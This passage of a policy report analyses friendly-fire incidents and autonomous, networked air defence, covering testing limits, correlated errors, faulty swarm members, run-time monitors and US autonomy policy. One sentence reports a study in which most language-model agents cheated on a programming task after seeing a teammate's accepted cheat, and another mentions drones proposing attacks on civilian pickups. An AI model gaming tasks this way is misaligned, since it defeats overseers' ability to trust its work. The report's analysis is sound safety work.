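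By 2024 the Gettysburg had much of what the board had found missing, so the later case is harder to reconcile with the expectation that better links will solve the problem.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two other incidents are often listed with these, but too little is known about them yet to support a conclusion about networks or automation.

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. Within days, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting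 Down US F-15s*).

The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single pilot fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Janes later called the single-fighter claim uncorroborated. Iranian pilots have said that their own air raid caused the confusion, though they have a strong motive to say so.

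It was also unclear whether the F-15Es were answering IFF queries. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if an aircraft doesn't reply but shows no hostile intent, a pilot should go and look at it rather than shoot. If the reports that a crewed fighter fired are right, someone close enough to look made the mistake, and the case has little to do with automatic classification.

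On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The finding leaves out which aircraft it was and whether it had a crew. The Pentagon has announced that it will use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an anonymous official confirmed American forces had fired on the F-16, but Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit it. The full investigation continues.

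First accounts of such incidents can be wrong. According to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), Central Command said in December 2024 that the F/A-18 had just taken off from the Truman, and mentioned only one aircraft. A year later, investigators reported that the jet had been coming in to land, that a second had a near miss, and that the cruiser had targeted a third.

### Five causes

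The same five causes come up repeatedly, in different proportions.

| Cause | Gettysburg, 2024 | Tornado, 2003 | F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing identity signal | IFF replies did not match the shared tracks | The aircraft's IFF had failed | Unclear |
| Shared error | Other ships had the same software fault | The battery worked almost alone | Not known |
| Unfamiliar partners | Together for 7 of the previous 45 days | US battery, British jet | US jets, Kuwaiti forces |
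| Time pressure | Investigators found there was enough time | About one minute to decide | Drones had just entered the airspace |
| Trust in the display | Crew relied on faulty data | Crew trained to trust the software | Not known |

**Missing identity signal.** By long custom, an aircraft must prove that it is friendly, and one that fails to do so will almost certainly be treated as hostile (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989). This makes sense if nearly every friendly aircraft can answer and hostile ones are common, but neither was true in Iraq. If IFF had failed on just 1% of the 41,000 coalition flights, there would have been 410 silent friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles, making about 98% of the silent objects friendly. Speed, height and course would still have told most of them apart, but silence alone was hardly evidence that an object was hostile.

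During an attack, a larger share of unidentified contacts are hostile. The Houthis had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times, and some of the unidentified objects near the Truman that night were weapons. A rule for handling unknown contacts that is sensible during a raid may therefore be dangerous half an hour later, when the raid is over and the jets are coming home. There was some confusion aboard the Gettysburg about whether the threat had ended.

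Sharing data doesn't correct an error that everyone on the network makes for the same reason. In April 2003, two batteries and a command centre all took a Navy jet for a missile, perhaps because all three applied the same criteria to the same flight path. The Aegis fault could have had a similar effect, because any other ship with the same software might also have failed to match the jets' replies. Sharing helps with such errors only when somebody on the network has different evidence, like the staff lawyer who saw friendly symbols.

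Learned classifiers could make shared errors harder to find, because no inquiry can read them as a list of rules. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria and point out that they were too broad. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that the equivalent mistake can now lie in an AI system's training data and model weights.

**Unfamiliar partners.** The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Truman deployed together in the same US Navy strike group but spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One official on the group's staff told investigators that joint training had meant working down a list, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The two ships gave the returning aircrews conflicting information.

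In 2003 the coordination gap was between the air campaign's command centre in Saudi Arabia and the land command in Kuwait to which the Army's air defences answered. The Tornado's crew correctly flew the return route for their base, but whoever wrote it had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Allies have also nearly hit each other at sea. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone, which survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

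**Time pressure** was a stronger factor in the Tornado case than aboard the Gettysburg. The British inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed it was a missile aimed at them, and they had been trained to react quickly and engage early. Even when waiting is the right choice, it leaves less time to respond. The example base would have three and a half minutes' warning of a low-flying cruise missile, so one more minute of watching would use up more than a quarter of that time.

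The Cove, an Australian Army publication, puts the time from the Tornado's classification to its destruction at three minutes. Even on that longer figure, a crew with no data link and a poor radio connection had little time to check with anyone else, while the Gettysburg's crew had a strike group to consult.

Both crews trusted their displays, for different reasons. The Patriot crew saw the label "anti-radiation missile" and had learned to act on it. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms, so they had little practice in disagreeing with the software. The Gettysburg's crew saw no friendly identity on their display and treated its absence as evidence because they thought that IFF and Link 16 were working. Investigators called this "expectation and false belief". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*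 (2025) reports that investigators also found people up and down the chain of command who had missed warning signs or kept their concerns to themselves.

Business Insider reports that the Navy had known for months, since early in the deployment, of "significant degradation" in the system that let the Gettysburg work with other units, including tracking and identification. That knowledge did not reach the people looking at the screens. An operator who wrongly believes that IFF is working infers that an unknown contact is an enemy, instead of looking for other evidence as they would if they knew it was broken.

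### Would automation have avoided the human errors?

Much of what happened on the Gettysburg seems to support using more automation. People forgot to pass on a fault at a change of shift, missed or ignored calls to cease fire, and took almost five minutes to react to news that their own side was under attack. Others in the group had correct information about the jets. Software that compared each target with every friendly position known to any ship could have flagged the conflict in less than a second.

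Such software would have needed sound data, though. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary that appeared before the investigation, argues that working automatic identification would have prevented the shot. That is probably true, but the automatic identification was not working because of a fault in the software that connected it to the tracks. A program making the captain's decision from the Gettysburg's own data would also have had the jets listed as unknown contacts. A rule against firing at unknown contacts would have spared the jets, but it would also have stopped the program from firing at a real cruise missile that the ship had not yet identified. The people who wrote the rules would have had to choose between those risks.

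The Tornado case is direct evidence that automation does not remove the error, since a fully automatic battery would also have fired at the aircraft, perhaps sooner. The software worked as designed but produced the wrong label, because somebody had made a mistake much earlier when setting the criteria. Nobody at the battery misread a radar echo or forgot a step in the procedure.

### Would automation have removed the last check?

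The opposite conclusion from these cases is that a person must approve each shot. The British inquiry thought that a Patriot crew with a better view of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF broken. A person could also have waited, which would probably have prevented the mistaken shot. On the Gettysburg, some of the evidence that the aircraft were friendly, such as the carrier recovering its jets at the time, was of a kind that a person can weigh but that is hard to write into a rule. The Defense Science Board, which had seen classified evidence, recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's actions.

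However, both shots already had a human in the loop. The Patriot crew chose to launch, and the captain of the Gettysburg decided to engage. The human check may have worked for the Gettysburg's third target, but the reason the ship held fire is not public.

How useful a human check is depends on what information the operator has that the software lacks. Suppose the software wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. An operator who can see flight plans, hear the pilots and ask another ship might reject nine out of ten wrong labels, which would cut the rate to one in 10,000. An operator who sees only the icon has no grounds for rejecting any of them, so the rate stays the same. The Patriot crew in March 2003 had little more than the icon to go on. The Gettysburg's captain nominally had the wider information, but he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him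 recover it.

Neither conclusion fits both cases, partly because "automation" covers several jobs. Automating the decision to fire would not have helped with bad criteria or broken IFF, but an automatic warning that something was broken might have helped in both cases. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every crew confirm their aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning light come on for every kind of failure. A similar warning on the Gettysburg's consoles that IFF replies were not matching the tracks would have given the new shift a reason to distrust the word "unknown". In 1996, CEC already warned its operators when its data were not accurate enough for a shot.

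Giving operators more control also slows the defence. The Board accepted that Patriot's largely automatic procedure would be needed against heavy missile attacks, when a crew checking each target by hand would soon fall behind. In Iraq there were only nine missiles in 30 days, and crews could have taken more care. The Board expected later wars to be harder because batteries would have to handle missiles and aircraft at the same time. The Gettysburg faced that situation, with cruise missiles, drones and returning fighters in the same stretch of sky within a few hours.

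## Can the behaviour of a cooperating group be predicted and tested before use?

Engineers can predict some of what a cooperating group of machines will do, but have no general method for predicting all of it. After Patriot shot down a Tornado in 2003, investigators could read the system's criteria and find the flaw. Testers have to find such flaws before anyone relies on the system, and they have far more to examine in a group than in a single missile battery.

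One of the base's camera drones is fairly easy to test alone. A tester can fly it in wind and rain, show it trucks at various distances and record how often it recognises them. In a group, the drone's behaviour also depends on where the other drones are, which messages reach it and when they arrive, so drones that each do well alone won't necessarily do well together. To predict how the group would perform against an opponent's machines, the tester would also have to know how those machines react, but the opponent keeps the machines' software secret and may change it after watching the group at work.

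*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that military AI should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that people can follow its reasons. A system can have one quality without the other. After thousands of flights, an operator may know that a trained team of pursuit drones usually catches an intruder but not know why the team took a particular route.

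### Emergent behaviour

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), also published by UNIDIR, uses the term "emergent behaviour" for group behaviour that nobody programmed, that arises from the interaction between robots, and that the rules for a single robot don't readily explain.

In a hypothetical example, six camera drones hover in a ring around the base, 60 degrees apart. To keep the ring even, each drone moves every ten seconds to the midpoint between its two neighbours' last reported positions. A gust then pushes one drone 12 degrees along the ring. At the next move that drone returns to its place, but its neighbours each shift 6 degrees. Their own neighbours then react, and within about a minute all six drones are swinging back and forth by four degrees every ten seconds, without ever settling.

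No drone is broken, and none has a rule that tells it to swing. With five drones the same rule works well, because each move shrinks the leftover swing by about a fifth, so a trial with five would miss the problem. A trial with six might also miss it if their clocks differed, because the swing also dies out when the drones move one after another. Once someone has found the cause, it is easy to fix by having each drone move only halfway to the midpoint.

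Emergent behaviour can sometimes be predicted. Simple algebra shows that this rule fails for any even number of drones that move at the same time. But the algebra is simple only because each drone does nothing except average two positions, while real drones also avoid collisions, save battery power and react to what they see.

Experts disagree about how far prediction can go. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some participants in UN talks in 2016 called autonomous swarms inherently unpredictable, while other experts think engineers can predict simple patterns but not the details. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a group's behaviour from its members' rules. They also point out that emergence can solve problems that engineers can't solve by other means.

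In a paper on the control of swarms, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) explains that engineers, lacking such a method, make small changes to the drones' algorithms and repeat the experiment until the group does what they want. The Consortium warns that checking each drone against its specification does not verify the group, although it expects that researchers may eventually solve this problem.

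### How much can tests cover?

Ten platforms with five modes each, such as searching, tracking, returning, charging and standing by, can combine those modes in 5¹⁰ ways, or about 9.8 million. If each of the 45 links between pairs of platforms can be up or down, there are also 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, link patterns for every combination of modes.

A computer that simulated a million cases a second would take ten seconds to cover the modes and just over a year to cover the links. Covering every combination of modes and links would take about eleven million years, and an eleventh platform would multiply that time by 5,120. Engineers call this growth the state space explosion. These figures don't include the platforms' positions, the weather or anything an enemy does.

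Testers don't need to try every case. If the ten platforms were interchangeable, only the number in each mode would matter, which leaves 1,001 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can also cover every pair of modes for every pair of platforms. These tests would catch a fault that appears whenever one drone is charging while another is tracking, but they could miss one that needs three conditions at once, as serious accidents often do. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts three separate failures behind the Tornado's loss and argues that any two of them would have been manageable.

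Even a long run of successful trials is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a group completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. So 300 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%. A group that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. If it then flew one mission a day, it would have a 97% chance of failing at least once within a year.

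To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. They might have to start again after a major software update. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the trials. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a report on what it calls "known unknowns", failures that are certain to happen eventually but nobody can specify in advance. These failures occur partly because the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers had.

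Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such failures "normal accidents" and argued that they are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for people to step in. A tightly linked group of weapons fits that description. But the argument includes no failure rate, and Scharre accepts that better design and testing make accidents rarer.

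### When the members share an error

A second drone's check adds little if that drone makes the same mistakes as the first, and a majority vote has the same weakness. Suppose five classifiers, programs that sort objects into types, each mislabel 10% of objects. Three or more will be wrong about the same object only about 0.9% of the time if their errors are independent. But if all five are copies of one model and make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

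Most real groups fall in between. If half of each classifier's errors come from a cause that affects all five, such as fog or a gap in the training data, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time. Voting can even increase the error rate. If exactly three of the five are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong about 17% of the time. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a general upper limit on the majority's error rate of twice the members' average.

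Adding more voters soon stops helping. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the members' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, five members are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten. If something misleads most of the members, such as a type of vehicle missing from all their training data, the majority will be wrong however many drones vote.

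Buying software from different makers may not stop machines from failing together. Engineers tried a similar approach, called N-version programming, long before neural networks were common. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a voter compares the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in 27 versions written at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected by chance.

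Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

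Classifying images is closer to the drones' task than answering exam questions. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers' judgments were more similar to each other than to people's, even when the classifiers had different network designs or had learned from different sets of labels. The base would therefore probably gain more by asking a person who can see the image than by sending a second drone with the same software. Checking the camera's label against a radar reading would probably also help more than a second drone, because white paint on a pickup does not change the speed a radar measures.

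### One faulty or captured member

A single faulty platform can also mislead a group whose other members are working properly. Suppose drones combine their data by repeated averaging, and one drone's software freezes so that it keeps sending the same number. All the others will gradually move to that number, whether there are five of them or fifty. The drones can guard against this by ignoring the highest and lowest figures they receive, but then they may also ignore a drone that is the only one to detect something real.

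In the worst case, a faulty member can send any message, including different messages to different partners. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that if messages carry no unforgeable signature, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f faulty ones. Four platforms can tolerate one such fault, and ten can tolerate three.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three members are too few. In terms of drones, suppose drone A leads and orders B and C to return to base. B receives "return" from A, but C reports that A told it to stay. Either C is misreporting the order or A gave two different orders, and B cannot tell which. Adding a fourth drone, D, solves this problem. B, C and D tell each other what A said, so each has three reports, one from A and two from the others, and follows the majority. If C is faulty, B and D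 still each have two reports of "return". If A is faulty, the other three all hold the same set of reports and so make the same choice.

The basic solution assumes that every message arrives, which a military radio network can't guarantee. Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit, because C can no longer misreport A's message. But if an enemy captures a drone with its keys intact, the drone can still send correctly signed messages about things its camera never recorded. The theorem covers only whether the working drones agree, so they may all agree on a false track.

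Shared perception has a similar weakness, because the receiver's neural network merges a partner's features before anyone can inspect them. The receiver can check partners against each other. If one drone reports a truck where two others have a clear view of an empty road, software can give that drone less weight or alert the operator. This works only where the drones' views overlap, and they overlap little when the team has spread out to cover more ground. The comparison can also fail if the two drones that agree are running the same flawed model.

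Bad behaviour can also spread between software agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of language-model agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. This may not apply to drones that exchange tracks and bids rather than imitate a teammate's written work.

### Meeting an opponent's machines

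A group that behaves well in every test may behave differently when another side's software reacts to it. Suppose two countries each keep 20% more drones over a disputed border than they count on the other side, and one starts with ten. The responses run 12, 14, 17 and so on, and pass 100 at the thirteenth. If commanders review the count once a day, this takes about two weeks, and someone will probably question the buildup. Software that responds every ten seconds passes 100 in just over two minutes. Each country could have tested its own rule for years against an opponent with a fixed number of drones and found nothing wrong.

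Scharre uses the stock market as an example. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs reacted in a way that drove prices down. Later research disputed parts of that account, and prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but the analyses broadly agree that automated trading made the fall worse. Exchanges now halt trading when a price drops too fast, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No regulator can call such a halt in a war, so each side would have to build limits into its own machines.

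The best-known attempt to explore this question is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. RAND calls the report exploratory. One game can show how such escalation could come about, but not how likely it is. The result also depends on the assumptions of the people who wrote the rules for how the imagined machines behaved.

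*CSIS's Algorithmic Stability* links the worry about a "flash war" both to fast weapons and to planners who might rely on AI recommendations they can't examine. The EU consortium's paper notes that if a swarm's own operators struggle to tell what it is doing, outsiders such as an opponent will find it harder still, and may not know whether it is armed. A surveillance swarm that drifts across a border could look like an attack.

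*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), from CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, argues that many of the more alarming predictions go beyond what the technology can do or overlook the larger process of planning and approval around each weapon. It rates the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from these commonly voiced concerns as low. But it also lists operators' overconfidence and the inability of current tests to evaluate AI among the serious risks, so its view of testing is close to Scharre's. Its reassuring conclusions depend on people remaining part of the process, and it predates the recent trials in which drones proposed their own targets.

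Agreed rules of behaviour could make encounters more predictable. Breaking Defense describes a wargame on this subject convened by Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security. Shugart found that current rules for ships and aircraft often don't fit uncrewed ones. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed vessel can't provide, and others apply only to crewed vessels and aircraft.

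### Can an operator correct a group in time?

For Scharre, controlling an autonomous system means being able to predict where it will work and correct it when it doesn't. When prediction is poor, operators have to rely more on correction, and a fault can do more harm the longer correction takes. If a faulty launcher fires at the wrong targets every ten seconds and the operator needs a minute to notice and stop it, it fires six times. Ten launchers with the same fault fire sixty times. If a person has to approve each shot, the first mistake may still get through, but they have a chance to stop the second. Scharre argues that human crews limited the damage in this way after Patriot's mistakes in 2003.

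Operators must understand what has gone wrong before they can correct a system. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when a string of failures and automatic reactions unfolded in 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The base's operator would have less than four minutes to deal with a low-flying missile.

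Live updates from every drone in a swarm take a lot of bandwidth, so the operator's picture is often late or incomplete, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The swarm also needs time to rearrange itself after each order. If it has partly broken up, repeated orders to rejoin can scatter it further. Sometimes it is best to wait, which researchers call "neglect benevolence", but a worried operator in the middle of an attack is unlikely to do that.

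Limiting the operator's choices can make orders more predictable. The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on "playbooks" of tactics that engineers prepare in advance, from which the operator picks one. Testers can then concentrate on a few dozen plays, but the operator may face a situation that none of them fits.

### What each safeguard leaves open

Simulation is the easiest way to look for problems, because a computer can run millions of cases and repeat any that go wrong. It would have quickly revealed the swinging ring of drones if the programmer had included simultaneous moves. But it can't reveal a problem whose cause is missing from the model. The EU consortium notes that simulations and controlled laboratories leave out much of the noise and weather that make swarms unpredictable. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) reports that most research still relies on simulations or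 on small robots with limited sensors and computing power.

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including cases nobody thought to simulate. But it covers only particular properties and holds only under its assumptions, as with Choi and colleagues' proof that bidding for tasks comes to an end. A proof that drones will never collide does not show whether they have identified a truck correctly. According to the consortium, proofs about whole swarms often fail in practice because the drones act at slightly different times, contain deliberate randomness and lack a complete picture of the group.

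Engineers can add a simple program, called a run-time monitor, to a drone instead of proving how its complicated main program will behave. The monitor checks each command during flight and overrides any that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. Because the monitor is small, engineers can test it thoroughly, even if the main program is a neural network.

The limit needs a margin to allow for stopping distance, delay and position error. A drone at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Half a second's delay adds 10 metres and a 10-metre position error adds another 10, so the monitor has to act 60 metres before the boundary. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its position error grows to 200 metres, it may cross the boundary while the monitor still shows it inside.

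Monitors on separate drones can also interfere with each other. Several drones that meet at a narrow gap may all stop to keep their distance, leaving the group safe but unable to proceed. A limit on the whole group's behaviour, such as a maximum number of shots before a person renews permission, requires the platforms to share a count. If their radios fail, the platforms can either stop firing or each use a small allowance fixed beforehand. Stopping leaves the base undefended, while the allowances add up if every launcher has the same fault.

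Commanders can also restrict where and for how long a group operates. They can do this without predicting how the group will behave inside the area, and it reduces the number of people and vehicles the group can meet. A working geographic limit would have automatically blocked the Swarm Forge drones' proposals to attack civilian pickups outside their area, but it would not have protected the same pickups if they had driven inside. Shorter missions reduce the chance that conditions change after the commander approves the plan, but a base needs defending day and night.

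### Staged trials and the Navy's drone boats

Trials with real machines can expose faults that a model leaves out. Testers usually start with one machine and add more in stages, and they may include simulated machines to make the group larger. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that demonstrations up to 2020 had mostly shown narrow tasks, such as flying in formation, searching an area or patrolling a boundary. In 2016, in one of the largest demonstrations, a combat aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones for a surveillance test. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recommend that trials also include an active adversary and the possible consequences of losing control. Such trials are expensive, and safety rules may prevent testers from creating the most dangerous conditions.

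Trials can reveal failures, as a US Navy test off California did in July 2025. Jeans (2025) reports for Reuters that a drone boat stalled during the test, which was meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed while the other lay adrift.

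Weeks earlier, another BlackSea drone vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that gave them autonomy. If that is right, the weak point was the connection between products, which a test of either product alone could easily miss. The towing accident involved only one autonomous boat, so it isn't evidence about swarms. The collision may not be evidence about swarms either, because the public accounts don't establish whether the two boats were exchanging positions. A boat that could detect an obstacle and stop would have avoided the collision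 without cooperating.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents, so other developers had little information to help them test their own boats for the same faults.

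## What do law and military policy require when the decision is spread across machines?

Armed forces must obey the law of war even when they use systems whose behaviour nobody can fully test beforehand. The law puts its duties on people and states, not on machines. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules, counts any violence against an enemy as an attack, even in defence, so firing an interceptor at an incoming aircraft falls under the same rules as bombing an airfield. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

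### Three rules and three machines

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that it would break either of the other two rules.

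Suppose the base's microphones detect an aircraft, the camera drone identifies it and a launcher fires. Distinction then depends mainly on the drone's label, and therefore on the people who trained and tested its software and set the level of confidence required for a label. If the drone labels the aircraft hostile with 70% confidence but sends only the word "hostile", the launcher and its operator receive no sign of the uncertainty.

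The rule of distinction protects civilians, not a force's own side, so shooting down a friendly jet by mistake doesn't in itself break it. Rules of engagement and safety rules deal with that risk. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons covers mistaken attacks on both civilians and friendly forces with the term "unintended engagement", which means using force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

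If a village lies under the flight path, software can estimate where the wreckage would fall, but a person has to judge whether the risk to the villagers is proportionate to the danger to the base, because no sensor can measure that. Three minutes' warning leaves little time to decide, so a commander has to make most of this judgment beforehand, for example by forbidding shots over the village unless a missile is heading for the barracks. The launcher can apply that rule only if the radar has the right position and the drone has the right identification.

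The duty to take precautions is the one most weakened when several machines share the work. Suppose the drone gets a clearer view four seconds after the launch and identifies the target as an airliner. If the interceptor can still be diverted, somebody has to divert it. A crew in one room could shout a warning, but a network needs a message that withdraws an identification, a launcher that acts on it, and a rule for what happens if the radio link fails in those four seconds.

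### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The policy does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". The same is true of the 2023 version.

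Autonomous weapons outside a list of exemptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the one for acquisition the second time. Among other things, they check that:

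- the design lets people exercise judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target;
- the weapon finishes an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and testers have a plan for realistic conditions, including an enemy who interferes.

Before the military fields a weapon, senior reviewers also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

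The exemptions cover much of air defence. One applies to supervised weapons that defend occupied installations or crewed platforms, as long as the targets are equipment. It includes "networked defense", so the base's launcher could stand some distance away. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. All these weapons still need tests, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment.

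It is unclear how far the exemption covers area defence. If the base's network shoots down a drone heading for the barracks, it is clearly defending an occupied installation. If the drone is flying past to a town 30 kilometres away, the network is defending a region, and the text does not specify whether that counts as local defence. The directive itself also does not make clear whether "materiel", its word for equipment, includes an aircraft with a pilot inside. A planner could interpret both points generously and avoid the senior review.

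Outsiders can't check how often planners do so. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers.

### The version in force

The latest public version dates from 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense described it at the time as a clarification that added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new text, though it may have finished one without publishing it.

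The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter warning against any revision that shortens testing or weakens human judgment. In a separate memo on drone defence, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record a "risk of inaction" whenever they delay or refuse a request to use counter-drone systems, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo covers permission to field and use the systems, not individual shots. But a reviewer now has to justify the delay if they want one more test of how a new launcher works with the rest of a network, while nobody has to record the risk of approving it too soon.

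Congress may settle some of this by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed in June, that would write the review process into statute. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, manual control as a fallback, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The draft doesn't specify how much an operator must know or do before a weapon fires.

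### Is the weapon the drone, the group or the network?

The directive applies to each "weapon system", a term it takes from the Pentagon's dictionary. The dictionary defines it as one or more weapons together with all the equipment, people and services needed to make them self-sufficient. This definition could cover a single launcher or everything connected to it.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that both selects and engages targets. Suppose coordinating software at the base chooses which aircraft to engage and sends the choice to a launcher. The software has no weapon, the launcher does not select targets, and the camera drone is an unarmed platform, which the directive does not cover. None of them is an autonomous weapon system by itself, but together they select and engage a target without a person. Which checks apply therefore depends on whether the machines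 are treated separately or as one system.

| | Launcher alone | Group at the base | Whole military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior approval** | Arguably never required | Required unless the defence exemption applies | Required if any part falls outside the exemptions |
| **Tests** | Launcher with simulated target data | All platforms together, including lost links and wrong labels | Far too many combinations to cover |
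| **Legal review** | The launcher and its interceptor | How the group chooses targets and calls off shots | Every way in which data could lead to a shot |
| **A new drone joins** | Nothing changes | New tests, possibly a new approval | The review hardly ever ends |

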